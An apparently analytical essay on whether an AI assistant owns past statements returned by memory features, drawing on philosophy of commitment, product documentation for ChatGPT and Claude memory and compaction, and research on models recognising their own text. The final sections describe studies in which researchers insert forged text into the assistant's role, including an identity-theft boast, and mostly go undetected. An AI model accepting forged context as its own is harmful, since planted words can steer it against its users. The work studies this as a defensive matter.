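Ferrero doesn't require the later self to remember the decision, because "any other reliable record of it" will do, which matters for an assistant that has only a record. If Ana needs a quick answer in June and nothing relevant has changed, the assistant could let its opinion in favour of A stand. If she has since measured the shop's traffic, the assistant is better placed to judge than it was in March and should reconsider. If whoever runs the application has since told it to put low cost before speed, it no longer judges by the same values, and the old opinion doesn't represent its judgment. A replacement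 model with different inclinations would raise the same problem.

On Ferrero's view, the later self relies on the past decision as a sign of what she would decide now, which may seem to turn that decision back into testimony. Ferrero replies that the later self does more than predict a decision. She imagines deliberating well, from her own standpoint, and asks whether the earlier decision matches the result. An outside expert's advice could be excellent without meeting that test, because the expert may care about different things. The line between commitment and testimony is still sharper on Hinchman's view, where the later self doesn't begin from evidence.

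### Can deciding create a reason?

Suppose the assistant preferred A in March because it had misread a price list. If having preferred A were itself a reason to prefer A, the assistant could have made a bad choice more reasonable just by making it. Bratman called this bootstrapping. The objection is that a decision can't create a reason for itself.

Philosophers disagree about how much the bootstrapping objection rules out. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, reports that Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think intentions can affect a person's reasons only by breaking a tie, when there is sufficient reason for each of several options. Brunero offers a new version of the objection that applies to both views. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues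 that every version of the objection fails.

John Broome, who accepts the objection, suggests that a decision imposes a requirement of consistency instead of supplying a reason. If one claim plainly follows from another, you shouldn't believe the premise and reject the conclusion. But believing the premise doesn't give you a reason to believe the conclusion, because the premise may be false and you may do better to drop it. Likewise, you should either carry out your decision or repudiate it. Ferrero worries that if you can repudiate a decision whenever you like, it is hard to see how it bound you. Broome points to people's natural tendency to carry out their intentions unless they repudiate them. To Ferrero, this makes a decision seem like a lit fuse, because it takes effect without any further judgement.

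Ferrero's alternative uses Joseph Raz's exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons. On this view, the preference in March adds nothing to A's merits, but while it remains valid, the assistant doesn't have to reassess them. If the assistant finds out about the misread price list, the old preference loses its authority, and having been chosen before doesn't count in A's favor.

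Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, doubt there is a special problem to solve. Their example is a person who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and at noon walks out to buy one. If this is one action that takes all morning, her earlier self doesn't need to have authority over her.

The objection also shows a difference between commitment and testimony. An expert's opinion in favour of A legitimately adds to the evidence, and two independent experts are better than one. But if the assistant weighs the databases again in June, favours A, and then adds its March opinion as a further point for A, it may be counting the same considerations twice. If it treats the March opinion as a commitment, it either leaves the question closed or reopens it, and it doesn't count the opinion as a further point for A in either case.

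### Telling commitment from testimony

Suppose Ana asks the assistant in June which of two databases it would pick, and the memory feature supplies the line "Assistant would choose A over B". If that opinion is the assistant's commitment, the assistant should answer "A" unless something counts against it, without first checking how reliable its opinions about databases have been. An assistant that took the line as testimony might first check who wrote it and how good that source's advice usually is.

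This test isn't decisive alone, because people also often accept testimony without checking it. It works better for an opinion than for the speed figure. The assistant could adopt a trusted consultant's figure as its own, but the consultant's preference for A wouldn't automatically become the assistant's. An experimenter could therefore show the same line under the consultant's name and see whether the assistant still answered "A" as readily. Evidence that the advice given in March was generally poor wouldn't distinguish the two attitudes, since on Hinchman's account signs of unreliability also undermine trust in oneself.

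Ana could also ask why. In a lecture on assertion, Schlangen (2025) draws on Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic buck-passing. Anyone who asserts something can be challenged, but a speaker who learned it from someone else can pass the challenge on to that source. An assistant committed to its opinion would give reasons, such as "Your shop saves thousands of small orders, and A handles those well," while one that treated the opinion as testimony would refer her to the note from March.

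Reasons are easy to make up afterwards, as Shkolnikov's models did for choices that the experimenter had assigned to them. So Ana should check whether the assistant's preference depends on the reason it gives. She could tell it that the shop now saves all its orders in a single nightly batch. If it prefers A because of the small orders, it should reconsider. If it agrees that the reason no longer applies but reports that it still prefers A, it resembles Moran's patient, who accepts that nobody betrayed her but reports the same feeling as before. The test is less fair when the memory feature has stored the opinion without its reasons. A person can stand by a considered view after forgetting the grounds for it, though she should at least be willing to look for them again.

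If the assistant later comes to favour B, it could tell Ana "I preferred A in March, but I've changed my mind" or "The recommendation from March was wrong." Both replies would direct her to B, but with the first the assistant accepts that the opinion was its own and that it owes her an explanation of the change, while with the second it corrects a source. If it recommends B as though the question had never come up, it does neither, and it resembles Sartre's young man, who shuffles from one choice to the other. Broome thinks that a person who repudiates a decision must at least think about it for a moment and distance herself from it.

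Neither formula fits if, say, the shop's traffic has tripled. The assistant may then truthfully say that A was right for the load Ana had in March and that B is right now. It hasn't changed its mind, and it still owns the earlier opinion. The wording of a reversal is also the easiest sign to imitate, because a model can learn that "I've changed my mind" is a polite way to introduce a new answer.

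The last test is how the assistant responds when other people have relied on its opinion. Suppose Ana paid for three years of A and trained two colleagues to run it because the assistant said it would choose A. An assistant that accepts responsibility would bring up the money and training itself when it recommends B, and would help her limit the loss. If it regarded the opinion as testimony, it might be sorry that the note had misled her, but it would treat her as someone who had relied on a poor source. It would also fail to take responsibility if it used either of Moran's two evasions, by telling her that she knew how often models change their answers or by announcing a fresh start and ignoring what she had spent. An opinion creates less responsibility than a promise, which raises the question of who, besides the assistant, is bound.

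These signs need not appear together. An assistant might defend A with good reasons but take no interest in the licence that Ana bought. It would then treat its opinion as a commitment in one respect but not in another, and a single score for "ownership" would hide this difference.

### Does a language model commit itself to anything?

Some philosophers think that a language model can't undertake a commitment in the first place. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws this view from Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which speakers keep score of what they and others have committed themselves to. If you say that A is faster than B, your listeners may hold you to the consequence that B is slower. When Ana reads the assistant's reply, she keeps score in this way, but on the sceptical view the assistant isn't keeping score with her. She treats the reply as a commitment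 because that is how people understand language.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a sceptical position by another route. *AI Assertion* sets two requirements for making assertions: a system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has had only its initial training fails the first requirement, because it has not been trained further to make its outputs correct. Models with such training may meet it, which leaves sanctions as the obstacle. Ana can complain in June about the advice she got in March, but her complaint doesn't alter the model's weights. The memory feature might store the complaint and so affect later replies, which could count as a sanction or merely as more information for the assistant.

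Other work is less conclusive. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers the thesis that chatbots can make assertions and that some of their present output qualifies, and finds weighty considerations on both sides. Schlangen shows that a short argument settles little here. If assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons, they don't assert. But someone convinced that they do assert can keep the first premise and conclude that they are persons.

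An experiment with Moore's paradox gives the sceptic some support. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each of 200 statements three endings. For example, a speaker called Robin said "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (paradoxical), "but that's okay" (coherent) or "but it isn't" (contradictory). They asked twelve models whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models ranked the paradoxical sentence below the coherent one and above the contradiction, as people do. In another version, Robin was reading the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adding a comment, so she wasn't vouching for it. The models then accepted the paradoxical sentence more often, on average by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

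So the models' judgements changed with what Robin was doing, as they should. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they could say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker of each sentence might be in. In one situation, a person has evidence that something is true but still believes it is false. As speakers, the models would say only that it was false, but as listeners they accepted that someone in that situation might say the paradoxical sentence. Their written reasoning often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise which sentences are paradoxical but don't treat the paradox as a rule speakers must obey.

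That is a reason to be wary of an assistant that merely uses the language of commitment, since it may have learned how a committed speaker sounds without holding itself to anything. But the models judged Robin's words, and the experiment didn't test whether they stood by their own.

It also doesn't prevent anyone from testing the assistant's conduct. Without first deciding whether models can assert, an experimenter can change the name on the note, remove the reason for preferring A, or tell the assistant about the three-year licence, and record what it does. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that conduct can even settle whether an AI system has a commitment. The system must be able to keep performing as well as its resources allow by changing its cognitive strategy when its internal constraints change. The strength of the commitment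 depends on which constraints make it fail. Fleig-Goldstein discusses commitments to norms rather than to particular statements, but one such norm could be to answer for what one has said. An experimenter might shorten the context available to the assistant in June and see whether it still finds a way to acknowledge its earlier opinion.

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they show commitment. Even if the sceptic is right, Ana would know whether the assistant's opinion was likely to hold and whether she would hear about it if it changed. Whether the assistant was committed to its opinion matters more when she wants to blame someone for the money she spent on A. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers working on the problem assign responsibility to a chatbot's owners. The paper objects that people can't make sense of their conversations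 with a chatbot unless they attribute the statements to the chatbot itself. If so, either the notion of responsibility has to become broader, or the chatbot's utterances aren't real speech and people lack the words for what it is doing.

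## What memory systems record and how they bring it back

The tests for telling commitment from testimony rely on the memory feature supplying a line such as "Assistant would choose A over B." Companies have changed how their products select, store and return such lines several times since 2024. Depending on the product, Ana's assistant might get back an exact transcript, half a line about her shop, or nothing.

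### ChatGPT's saved memories and summaries

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The promise would probably have gone on the list if Ana had told the model, "Remember that you promised to check my backups," but if she had just thanked it and closed the window, probably none of the three statements would have been available in June.

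In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds up notes from a user's chats without anyone asking. At first this supplemented the list because it wasn't good enough to work alone. OpenAI began releasing a more capable version in June 2026. It also revises notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

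Revision of this kind suits facts about Ana. "Ana is choosing between two databases" could sensibly become "Ana chose database A in March", although the new note leaves out the assistant's part in the choice. The promise is harder to revise, because the date doesn't show whether the assistant has fulfilled it. The process would need information about whether anyone has checked the backup plan. Otherwise it might store the promise long after the assistant had fulfilled it, or delete it as out of date while it was still open.

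Users can see and correct a memory summary, which OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as a high-level view that may omit things ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when that seems likely to help. A list of sources may then appear under the reply, with links to a past chat or a saved memory. Ana might be able to open the March conversation and see who gave the speed figure, but the model may have been working from a condensed note. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped a reply.

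Users can still go back to the older list where the option is available. Its one advantage for Ana's purposes is that saved memories are more stable than information from past chats, which can change as ChatGPT updates its selection of what is useful to remember.

### Claude's topics and chat search

Until July 2026, Claude's memory of a user's chats was a summary that the software rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Release notes* for July 10 announce the summary's replacement, a set of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. In August, Anthropic extended the new system to Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. The announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes the entries as short files, each on a particular topic, that users can read, edit and delete.

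The change in timing affects what the model could record about its own statements. When it writes an entry during the March conversation, the exchange is normally still in its context, with each message labeled by role. It could write "I told Ana that A handles 10,000 writes a second, from the vendor's benchmark." It could also write just "Database A: 10,000 writes/s", and the June session would then have only that entry.

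Editing can also hide a change of mind. Anthropic points out that correcting one file corrects every later conversation. Suppose Ana runs her test in April and changes the 10,000 in the file to 6,000. In June the assistant reads 6,000. Unless the file also records the correction, the assistant can't tell from it that it once gave her a different figure, so it can't acknowledge the error.

Claude can also search past chats, a feature that Anthropic's *Release notes* date to August 11, 2025. If Ana has a paid plan, she can ask "What did we discuss about databases?" The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages relevant to a request and adds them to the context. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible request from the model to a program,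 and the reply cites the original chats. Of Claude's features for ordinary users, this one is the most likely to recover what the assistant actually told her, and she can use the citation to check it.

Chat search works well for the figure and the opinion, which Ana can ask about when she needs them. It works less well for the assistant's promise to check her backup plan *before* proposing any change, because the assistant has to retrieve that promise without a reminder. If Ana has forgotten it and asks only how to prepare for the sale, little in her question would prompt the model to search for the promise or help the search software find it.

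A note can also outlast the conversation it came from. If Ana deletes the March chat, Anthropic keeps the memory entries from it until she deletes those too, so she would have a note with no transcript to check it against. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chat they came from is deleted. If Ana had instead turned memory off for the March chat before it began, the chat would leave no entry, but a later search could still find it.

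### Whose facts the systems keep

OpenAI and Anthropic describe good memory in terms of what the model remembers about the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT should carry forward what the user has told it, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and keep its information current. Its example of the first aim is a photographer who asks what to buy for an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names the equipment the photographer already owns and recommends a compatible flash trigger. Anthropic's similar list for Claude covers the user's work, the people and places in the user's life, preferences about communication and coding, and ongoing projects.

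Some of the three statements in Ana's case fit these lists better than others. The speed figure could be recorded as a detail of her project. The opinion could be recorded as a fact about her, such as "Ana uses database A", especially if she took the advice. The promise describes neither Ana nor her shop, though a model might record it as ongoing work. These products may still keep the assistant's own opinions and promises, but designers building a system to remember users have no particular reason to make it do so. An assistant that seems to disown a promise in June may therefore never have received it.

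How a developer measures memory also affects this. OpenAI describes a test in which the model has to recall something about the user to answer well, and earns a reward for using it correctly. The 2026 system did better on this test than its predecessors. A system could score higher on it without storing any of the assistant's opinions or promises.

LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat assistants' long-term memory, includes a category of questions about what the assistant said. Such a question might ask which figure the assistant gave Ana for database A. A correct answer would show that the software had preserved and retrieved the figure, but not whether the model stood by it or merely reported it. Similarly, a question about a promise's wording would not show whether the assistant would keep the promise when nobody mentioned it.

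### The notes of a coding agent

Coding agents, which edit and run programs, keep more of a record of their own work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with two kinds of memory. According to Anthropic's guide to the agent's memory, people write standing instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes in a feature called auto memory. Another page of the documentation calls these Claude's "notes to itself" and lists learned commands and mistakes to avoid as examples.

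The model labels each note as one of four types:

- *User* notes cover the person's role, expertise and working preferences.
- *Feedback* notes record corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed.
- *Project* notes record ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that nobody could work out from the code.
- *Reference* notes say where to find outside information.

If Ana had asked Claude Code about her databases, a project note could have read "Chose A over B because the shop saves many small orders." That would preserve the decision and its reason but might not show who decided, since the subject of "chose" could be Ana, the agent, or both. A feedback note would make this even less clear. If the agent suggested A and Ana agreed, the note might record her approval but not the agent's recommendation.

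When the model begins one of these notes with the usual block of labels, Claude Code adds the time of writing, so the model can later judge how current the note is. In June it could see that the figure was three months old. But the label doesn't establish who wrote the text, because the notes are ordinary text files that Ana can edit.

Only part of the memory comes back automatically. Claude Code loads an index at the start of every conversation, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the detailed files when it needs them. If a promise appears only in a detailed file about backups, the model will not see it until it opens that file. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so the agent's own summary of a conversation can become the only remaining record.

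Developers building their own applications on Claude can give it similar files through a memory tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends a pattern for multi-session software projects. The first session sets up a progress log and a checklist of features, and each later session starts by reading them and ends by updating the log. The model should mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end, not just after writing the code. An unfinished item on such a list is the closest these products come to recording a promise. For example, "Check Ana's backup plan before proposing changes" could stay on the list unchecked until the assistant had done it, and the model would see it without Ana having to ask.

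### Summaries that replace a long conversation

A conversation can also grow too long for the model's context. Compaction deals with this by replacing the older part with a summary. This happens within a single session, but it leaves the model in much the same position as a new session would, because its context now holds only a rewritten version of the original words. According to Anthropic, Claude's chat apps have summarised long conversations this way since November 2025.

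Anthropic's *Compaction*, a developers' guide from the spring of 2026, describes the main case in which stored text returns in the assistant's role. When the context passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the model writes a summary. The developer's software sends the summary back as part of an assistant message, and Anthropic's software drops everything before the summary.

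The default prompt for the summary begins "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above." It calls for anything that would help the model carry on, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. An older version of the feature, which Anthropic published in its code for developers and has since retired, described the summary as being for "you (or another instance of yourself)". Its more detailed list of what to keep included "Decisions made and their rationale" and "Any promises made to the user". Under that prompt, Ana's promise and the reason for preferring A both belonged in the summary. The current default prompt doesn't mention promises or the reasons for decisions, though a model could still include them under "anything that would be helpful".

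Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, from the autumn, suggests that developers write their own summary prompt when the default summary loses something needed later in the conversation. Developers can also keep the most recent messages word for word and summarise only the older ones. The promise would then keep its exact wording until it was old enough to be summarised.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has used different wording. The template in its open-source code calls for "a handoff summary for another LLM" (large language model), and the introduction to the finished summary begins "Another language model started to solve this problem". The new context also includes recent messages from the user, while the assistant's side of the conversation is carried over in the summary. If Ana had used this version, the model could have received her words as she wrote them and the assistant's words as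 a report from another model. The same model may work before and after the summary, so the difference between "you have written" and "another language model" comes from the template.

Codex has since stopped using readable summaries. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's servers now return a shortened list of items, one of which is encrypted. OpenAI designed this item to preserve the model's "latent understanding of the original conversation". It may preserve more than a short text could, but neither Ana nor a researcher could read it to check whether the promise was still there.

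### Where the words reappear

The assistant gave its opinion in March under the assistant role, but most of these systems, apart from compaction, bring old material back under a different label. Claude's memory tool returns its files labeled as tool output, like the results of a web search or database query. The application carries out the request, and the model reads whatever the application returns, so a developer could add "You said this on March 12" to a note or remove a speaker's name from it.

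Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. Users can write this file themselves, but the /init command has the model study the code and draft it. In the next session, Anthropic's software presents that draft as though it came from the user. This is the reverse of a prefill, which puts someone else's words in the model's role. Similarly, if Ana added the line "Use database A" because the assistant had recommended it, the model would later receive that recommendation as her instruction.

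For the automatic notes in ChatGPT and the Claude apps, the companies' help articles describe what users can see and change, but not which role the notes occupy in the context. One indirect clue about Claude comes from *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), in which the programmer Simon Willison recounts asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he couldn't find in its published prompt. It replied that separate blocks of text follow the published part, including ones about the memory system and tools for searching past chats. A model is more reliable when it describes text in its context than when it explains a choice it has no record of. It can still misdescribe that text, though, and its reply doesn't establish how Anthropic labels the stored notes.

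The role label on a retrieved statement is worth recording in any experiment, because models may judge the same sentence differently under different roles. If a model treats a note from its memory tool as testimony, it may be responding to the tool label rather than to the statement's age.

### What drops out

Suppose the assistant told Ana in March, "I'd choose A over B, because your shop saves thousands of small orders, but I'd think again if you moved to nightly batches." A memory system might record this as lines like these.

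| Stored line | What the June session can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| "Ana prefers database A." | That the opinion was the assistant's, why it held that opinion, and what would change it |
| "Recommended A over B." | Who recommended it, when, and why |
| "March 12: I recommended A because of many small orders." | That a move to nightly batches would reopen the question |

With the first line, the assistant has no statement of its own to stand by or disown. If it tells Ana in June that B would be better, it seems to be disagreeing with her preference when it is reversing its own advice. With the second, it could reasonably ask whether the recommendation came from Ana's consultant. Only the third lets it say "I recommended A in March because of your small orders," and even that line leaves out the condition on the advice. Losing a condition or a "probably" also makes the old statement look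 like stronger evidence than it was.

The word "I" in a stored note may refer to the assistant, to Ana if the software copied one of her messages, or to the writer of a document she pasted into the chat. Even when it clearly refers to the assistant, it doesn't identify the model. In a published system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 that the user may have selected a Claude Fable model and that a safeguard may have redirected the request to Opus 5. The model that answered Ana in March may therefore not have been the one she selected.

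### What the instructions ask for

If the right words do reach the June session, the model's response depends partly on any instructions that come with them. When a developer switches on Claude's memory tool, Anthropic's software automatically adds instructions to the system prompt. In them, Anthropic tells the model in capital letters to look at its memory directory before doing anything else, and to check it for "earlier progress". Anthropic also tells the model to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, because its context might disappear at any moment.

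These instructions encourage the model to treat its files as its own unfinished work. They don't specify whether it should defend an old opinion, check an old figure or keep an old promise. The compaction prompt is meant to keep a task going, and it also doesn't specify how the model should treat its earlier statements. Anthropic says that the model in Claude Code treats both kinds of memory as context, not as rules that the software enforces. If two of a user's instructions conflict, the model may follow either one.

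A single sentence from the developer could have a much larger effect. If the developer told Ana's assistant never to contradict anything it had told the user before, it would repeat the 10,000 figure and keep recommending A. It would look committed to its past statements, but it would be consistent because it was following the developer's instruction. If the developer instead told it to treat all notes as unverified, it would appear to treat them as testimony, whatever it would have done without that instruction.

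This makes the behavior of the consumer apps hard to interpret. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, and the Opus 5 prompt mentions memory and chat search among the settings users can turn on. Willison concludes from his exchange with Fable 5.1 that important parts of the full prompt remain unpublished. If Ana's assistant says "As I told you in March," an outsider can't tell whether training or an unseen instruction produced the phrase. A researcher who builds an application directly on the model has more control, though the test would still include the instructions that the memory tool adds automatically.

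### Moving memories to another company's assistant

Users who switch assistants can take some of these notes with them. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memories and import memories from other AI services, though it describes importing as experimental. When Claude's business customers first got memory, VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise incognito for all* reported that they could move their memories to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The article also noted that Claude might not keep imported personal details unrelated to work, so an import may be incomplete.

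Similarly, a command in the coding agent Claude Code copies another agent's instruction files into CLAUDE.md, where the text will appear to the model as a message from the user. The /init command can also read instruction files for other tools, such as Cursor and Copilot, and include the relevant parts in a new file.

Suppose Ana switches from ChatGPT to Claude and brings along the line "I promised to check Ana's backup plan before proposing changes." The line accurately records ChatGPT's promise, but among Claude's memories, "I" would seem to mean Claude. Unless the import keeps a label such as "from ChatGPT", nothing shows that another company's assistant made the promise, and Claude might mistake it for its own. The label would show that Claude hadn't made the promise, though Ana might still expect Claude to honour it.

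The table compares the main systems as they stood in late 2026. A system can label the speaker of a whole block of text without labeling who originally made each statement in it.

| System | What it stores | Where it reappears | Is the speaker marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | Separate items that the user asks it to keep or that it finds useful | Later chats, sometimes with a link under the reply | Depends on the wording of the item |
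| ChatGPT memory since June 2026 | Notes drawn from many chats, revised over time | Later chats, sometimes with a link under the reply | Depends on the wording; a link may lead to the original chat |
| Claude memory | Short topic files, written during chats | Later chats and Cowork tasks | Depends on the wording of the file |
| Claude chat search | The past chats themselves | The result of a visible tool call, with citations | The cited chat shows who said what |
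| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions from people, sometimes drafted by the model | A user message | The user, even where the model wrote the text |
| Claude Code, auto memory | The model's notes, with a type and usually a date | An index at the start; other files when the model opens them | As the model's notes, though users can edit them |
| Claude memory tool | Files that the model writes and the developer's application holds | A tool result | Only if the file or the application says so |
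| Claude compaction at a token threshold | A summary of the earlier conversation | The assistant's role | The summary as a whole is the assistant's; speakers within it depend on the wording |
| Codex compaction | A shortened conversation with an encrypted item | In place of the earlier context | Readers can't check the encrypted part |

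## Whether a model can tell that past words are its own

Suppose the line "I'd choose A over B" turns up in the June context. Before Ana's assistant can stand by the line or disown it, it has to tell from clues in the text whether the words are its own. The line may have the assistant label. The wording may be unsurprising, meaning the model would have given those words a high probability. The style may be familiar, or the opinion may match what the model prefers now.

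None of these clues is a record of having said something, and each can point to the wrong author. Developers can put invented text in the assistant's role. A proverb is unsurprising whoever typed it, another company's assistant may write in a similar style, and Ana's consultant may prefer A too. A memory feature can also remove the clues from a statement the model did make by rewording it or returning it as a tool result. A model that relies on such clues can at best infer that it made a statement, as someone might infer from her old diary that she wrote it.

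A model's judgement about whether past words are its own can change what it does next. For example, Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that models were biased towards keeping an earlier answer, and that this bias disappeared when the model was told that another model had given the answer.

### How surprising the text is

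Researchers can measure how a model reacts to its own text without asking it anything. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities, and is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one token, about 0.7 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 2.3 nats when it splits it evenly among ten.

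Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the entropy of chat models is three to four times lower on text they generated than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats is like choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides authorship, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was smaller than with web pages, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion weights and essentially zero for models with 2 billion.

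Part of the explanation is that surprises add up. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it, and on a model's own output the average surprise equals the entropy. When Asvin G. and Lindsey added a token that was more surprising than expected, the entropy at the next step tended to rise, and when they added a less surprising one, it tended to fall. With S for the surprise, the change was roughly linear:

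ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar in every setting. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey also altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Pushing them towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy, and towards the pattern for low surprise lowered it.

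The effect arises in post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Before that stage, Llama 3.1 70B had about the same entropy on text from its chat version as on text from other models. In OLMo 3 32B, which is available in versions from each stage of its training, training on example replies produced the effect only when the text appeared in the assistant's role. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to text in the user's role and text with no role, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the entropy gap in all three cases.

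It is odd that the first two methods teach a model to react differently to its own text, since neither trains it on text it has just generated. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, so its replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. They don't claim to explain the effect fully.

If the memory feature returned the assistant's March answer to Ana word for word as a tool result, a fully trained model might therefore still react to it differently from someone else's text. But the experiments used simple prompts, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know what happens when a model's own words alternate with tool output and retrieved documents. Text memorised from training also produces low entropy. Low entropy means the text was easy for the model to predict, which is some evidence that the model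 wrote it but isn't a judgement by the model that it did.

### Recognising its own writing

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports an older experiment with a small model. The model summarised articles or continued passages. In a separate prompt, it received a text with the original article and instructions, and had to say whether it had written the text. This is closer to Ana's case than most of the later work, because the model read its own words outside the conversation that produced them.

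The chat model did only slightly better than chance at recognizing its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery compared how probable a "yes" was after the model's own text and after a human's. It was more probable after the model's own text in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection of texts. The version without post-training stayed at about 50%. When the chat model saw two texts side by side, it could also tell its own from those of other AI models in most collections, but this ability largely disappeared when the researchers trimmed the texts to the same length.

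The model didn't seem to recognize its own writing by how unsurprising it found the text, though doing so would have made it more accurate in most comparisons. Ackerman and Panickssery concluded that it was probably using knowledge of its own style from post-training. They also found a direction in its activations related to the idea of "self". By adding or subtracting this direction, they could make the model claim or deny having written practically any text, whoever the actual author was.

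Single words have hardly any style, so a model must rely on the conversation to tell where a word came from. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether you perceived something or imagined it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The model either received a pair of words and had to copy the second, or received only the first word and had to make up a partner. It then had to say whether the second word was its own or supplied.

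When the question came right after each pair, the models identified all of their own words. In a second experiment, they worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about any of them. Without feedback, they correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones.

The gap between those two figures could reflect a bias toward answering "supplied" rather than better memory for supplied words, since a model that always gave that answer would score 0% on its own words and 100% on supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues separated this bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of word apart by using the standard measure d′, which is zero when a model has no such ability. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models, though Llama 3.3 70B reached about 2.0 with the shorter lists and 1.6 with the longer ones. One version of Gemma got all its own words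 wrong in 376 of 400 runs.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both averages to about 57%, but it led the smallest Gemma model to give systematically reversed answers. Across the delayed tests, the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

The delay took place within one conversation, so the experiment didn't test memory between sessions. The result is still discouraging for designers who hope labels will solve the problem, because the conversation showed which words the model had received and which it had produced. Larger and newer models may use that kind of record better, as Llama 3.3 70B did.

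### Answers that someone has inserted

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on whole statements of opinion. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, in seven wordings each. For Claude Opus 4.5, they kept the 652 questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. They then inserted text in the assistant's role that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

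Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the insertions that imitated its reasoning before an answer, 35% of those that began an answer, and 9% of those that supplied a complete earlier answer, which are the closest match to a retrieved statement. It never flagged conversations that were entirely its own.

Opus 4.5 had written these insertions in separate requests that told it which side to argue. Wang and colleagues still counted "not me" as the correct reply, because the model hadn't produced the text in the conversation it was looking at. So the test doesn't measure whether a model recognises text generated by its own weights. The model presumably spotted the insertions because it wouldn't have written them unprompted. Ana's case has the same ambiguity. If the assistant says of its March opinion "I didn't write that," this could be true of the present conversation even if the same weights produced the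 opinion.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of genuine text the model claims as its own and the share of inserted text it flags, so guessing gives 50%. On complete earlier answers, Opus 4.5 scored near 50% with the standard question. It reached about 70% when it could reason first or when the question explained how insertions work and what to look for. Its accuracy fell when the question didn't mention insertion.

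Models rarely raise the matter themselves. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. When they asked the models for the probability that someone had tampered with the message, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ranking a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When they only told the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the replacement. In one case the inserted message had the assistant boasting of identity theft, and Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say". It objected that the message was out of character, and it would have had no such grounds for doubting a forged figure for database A.

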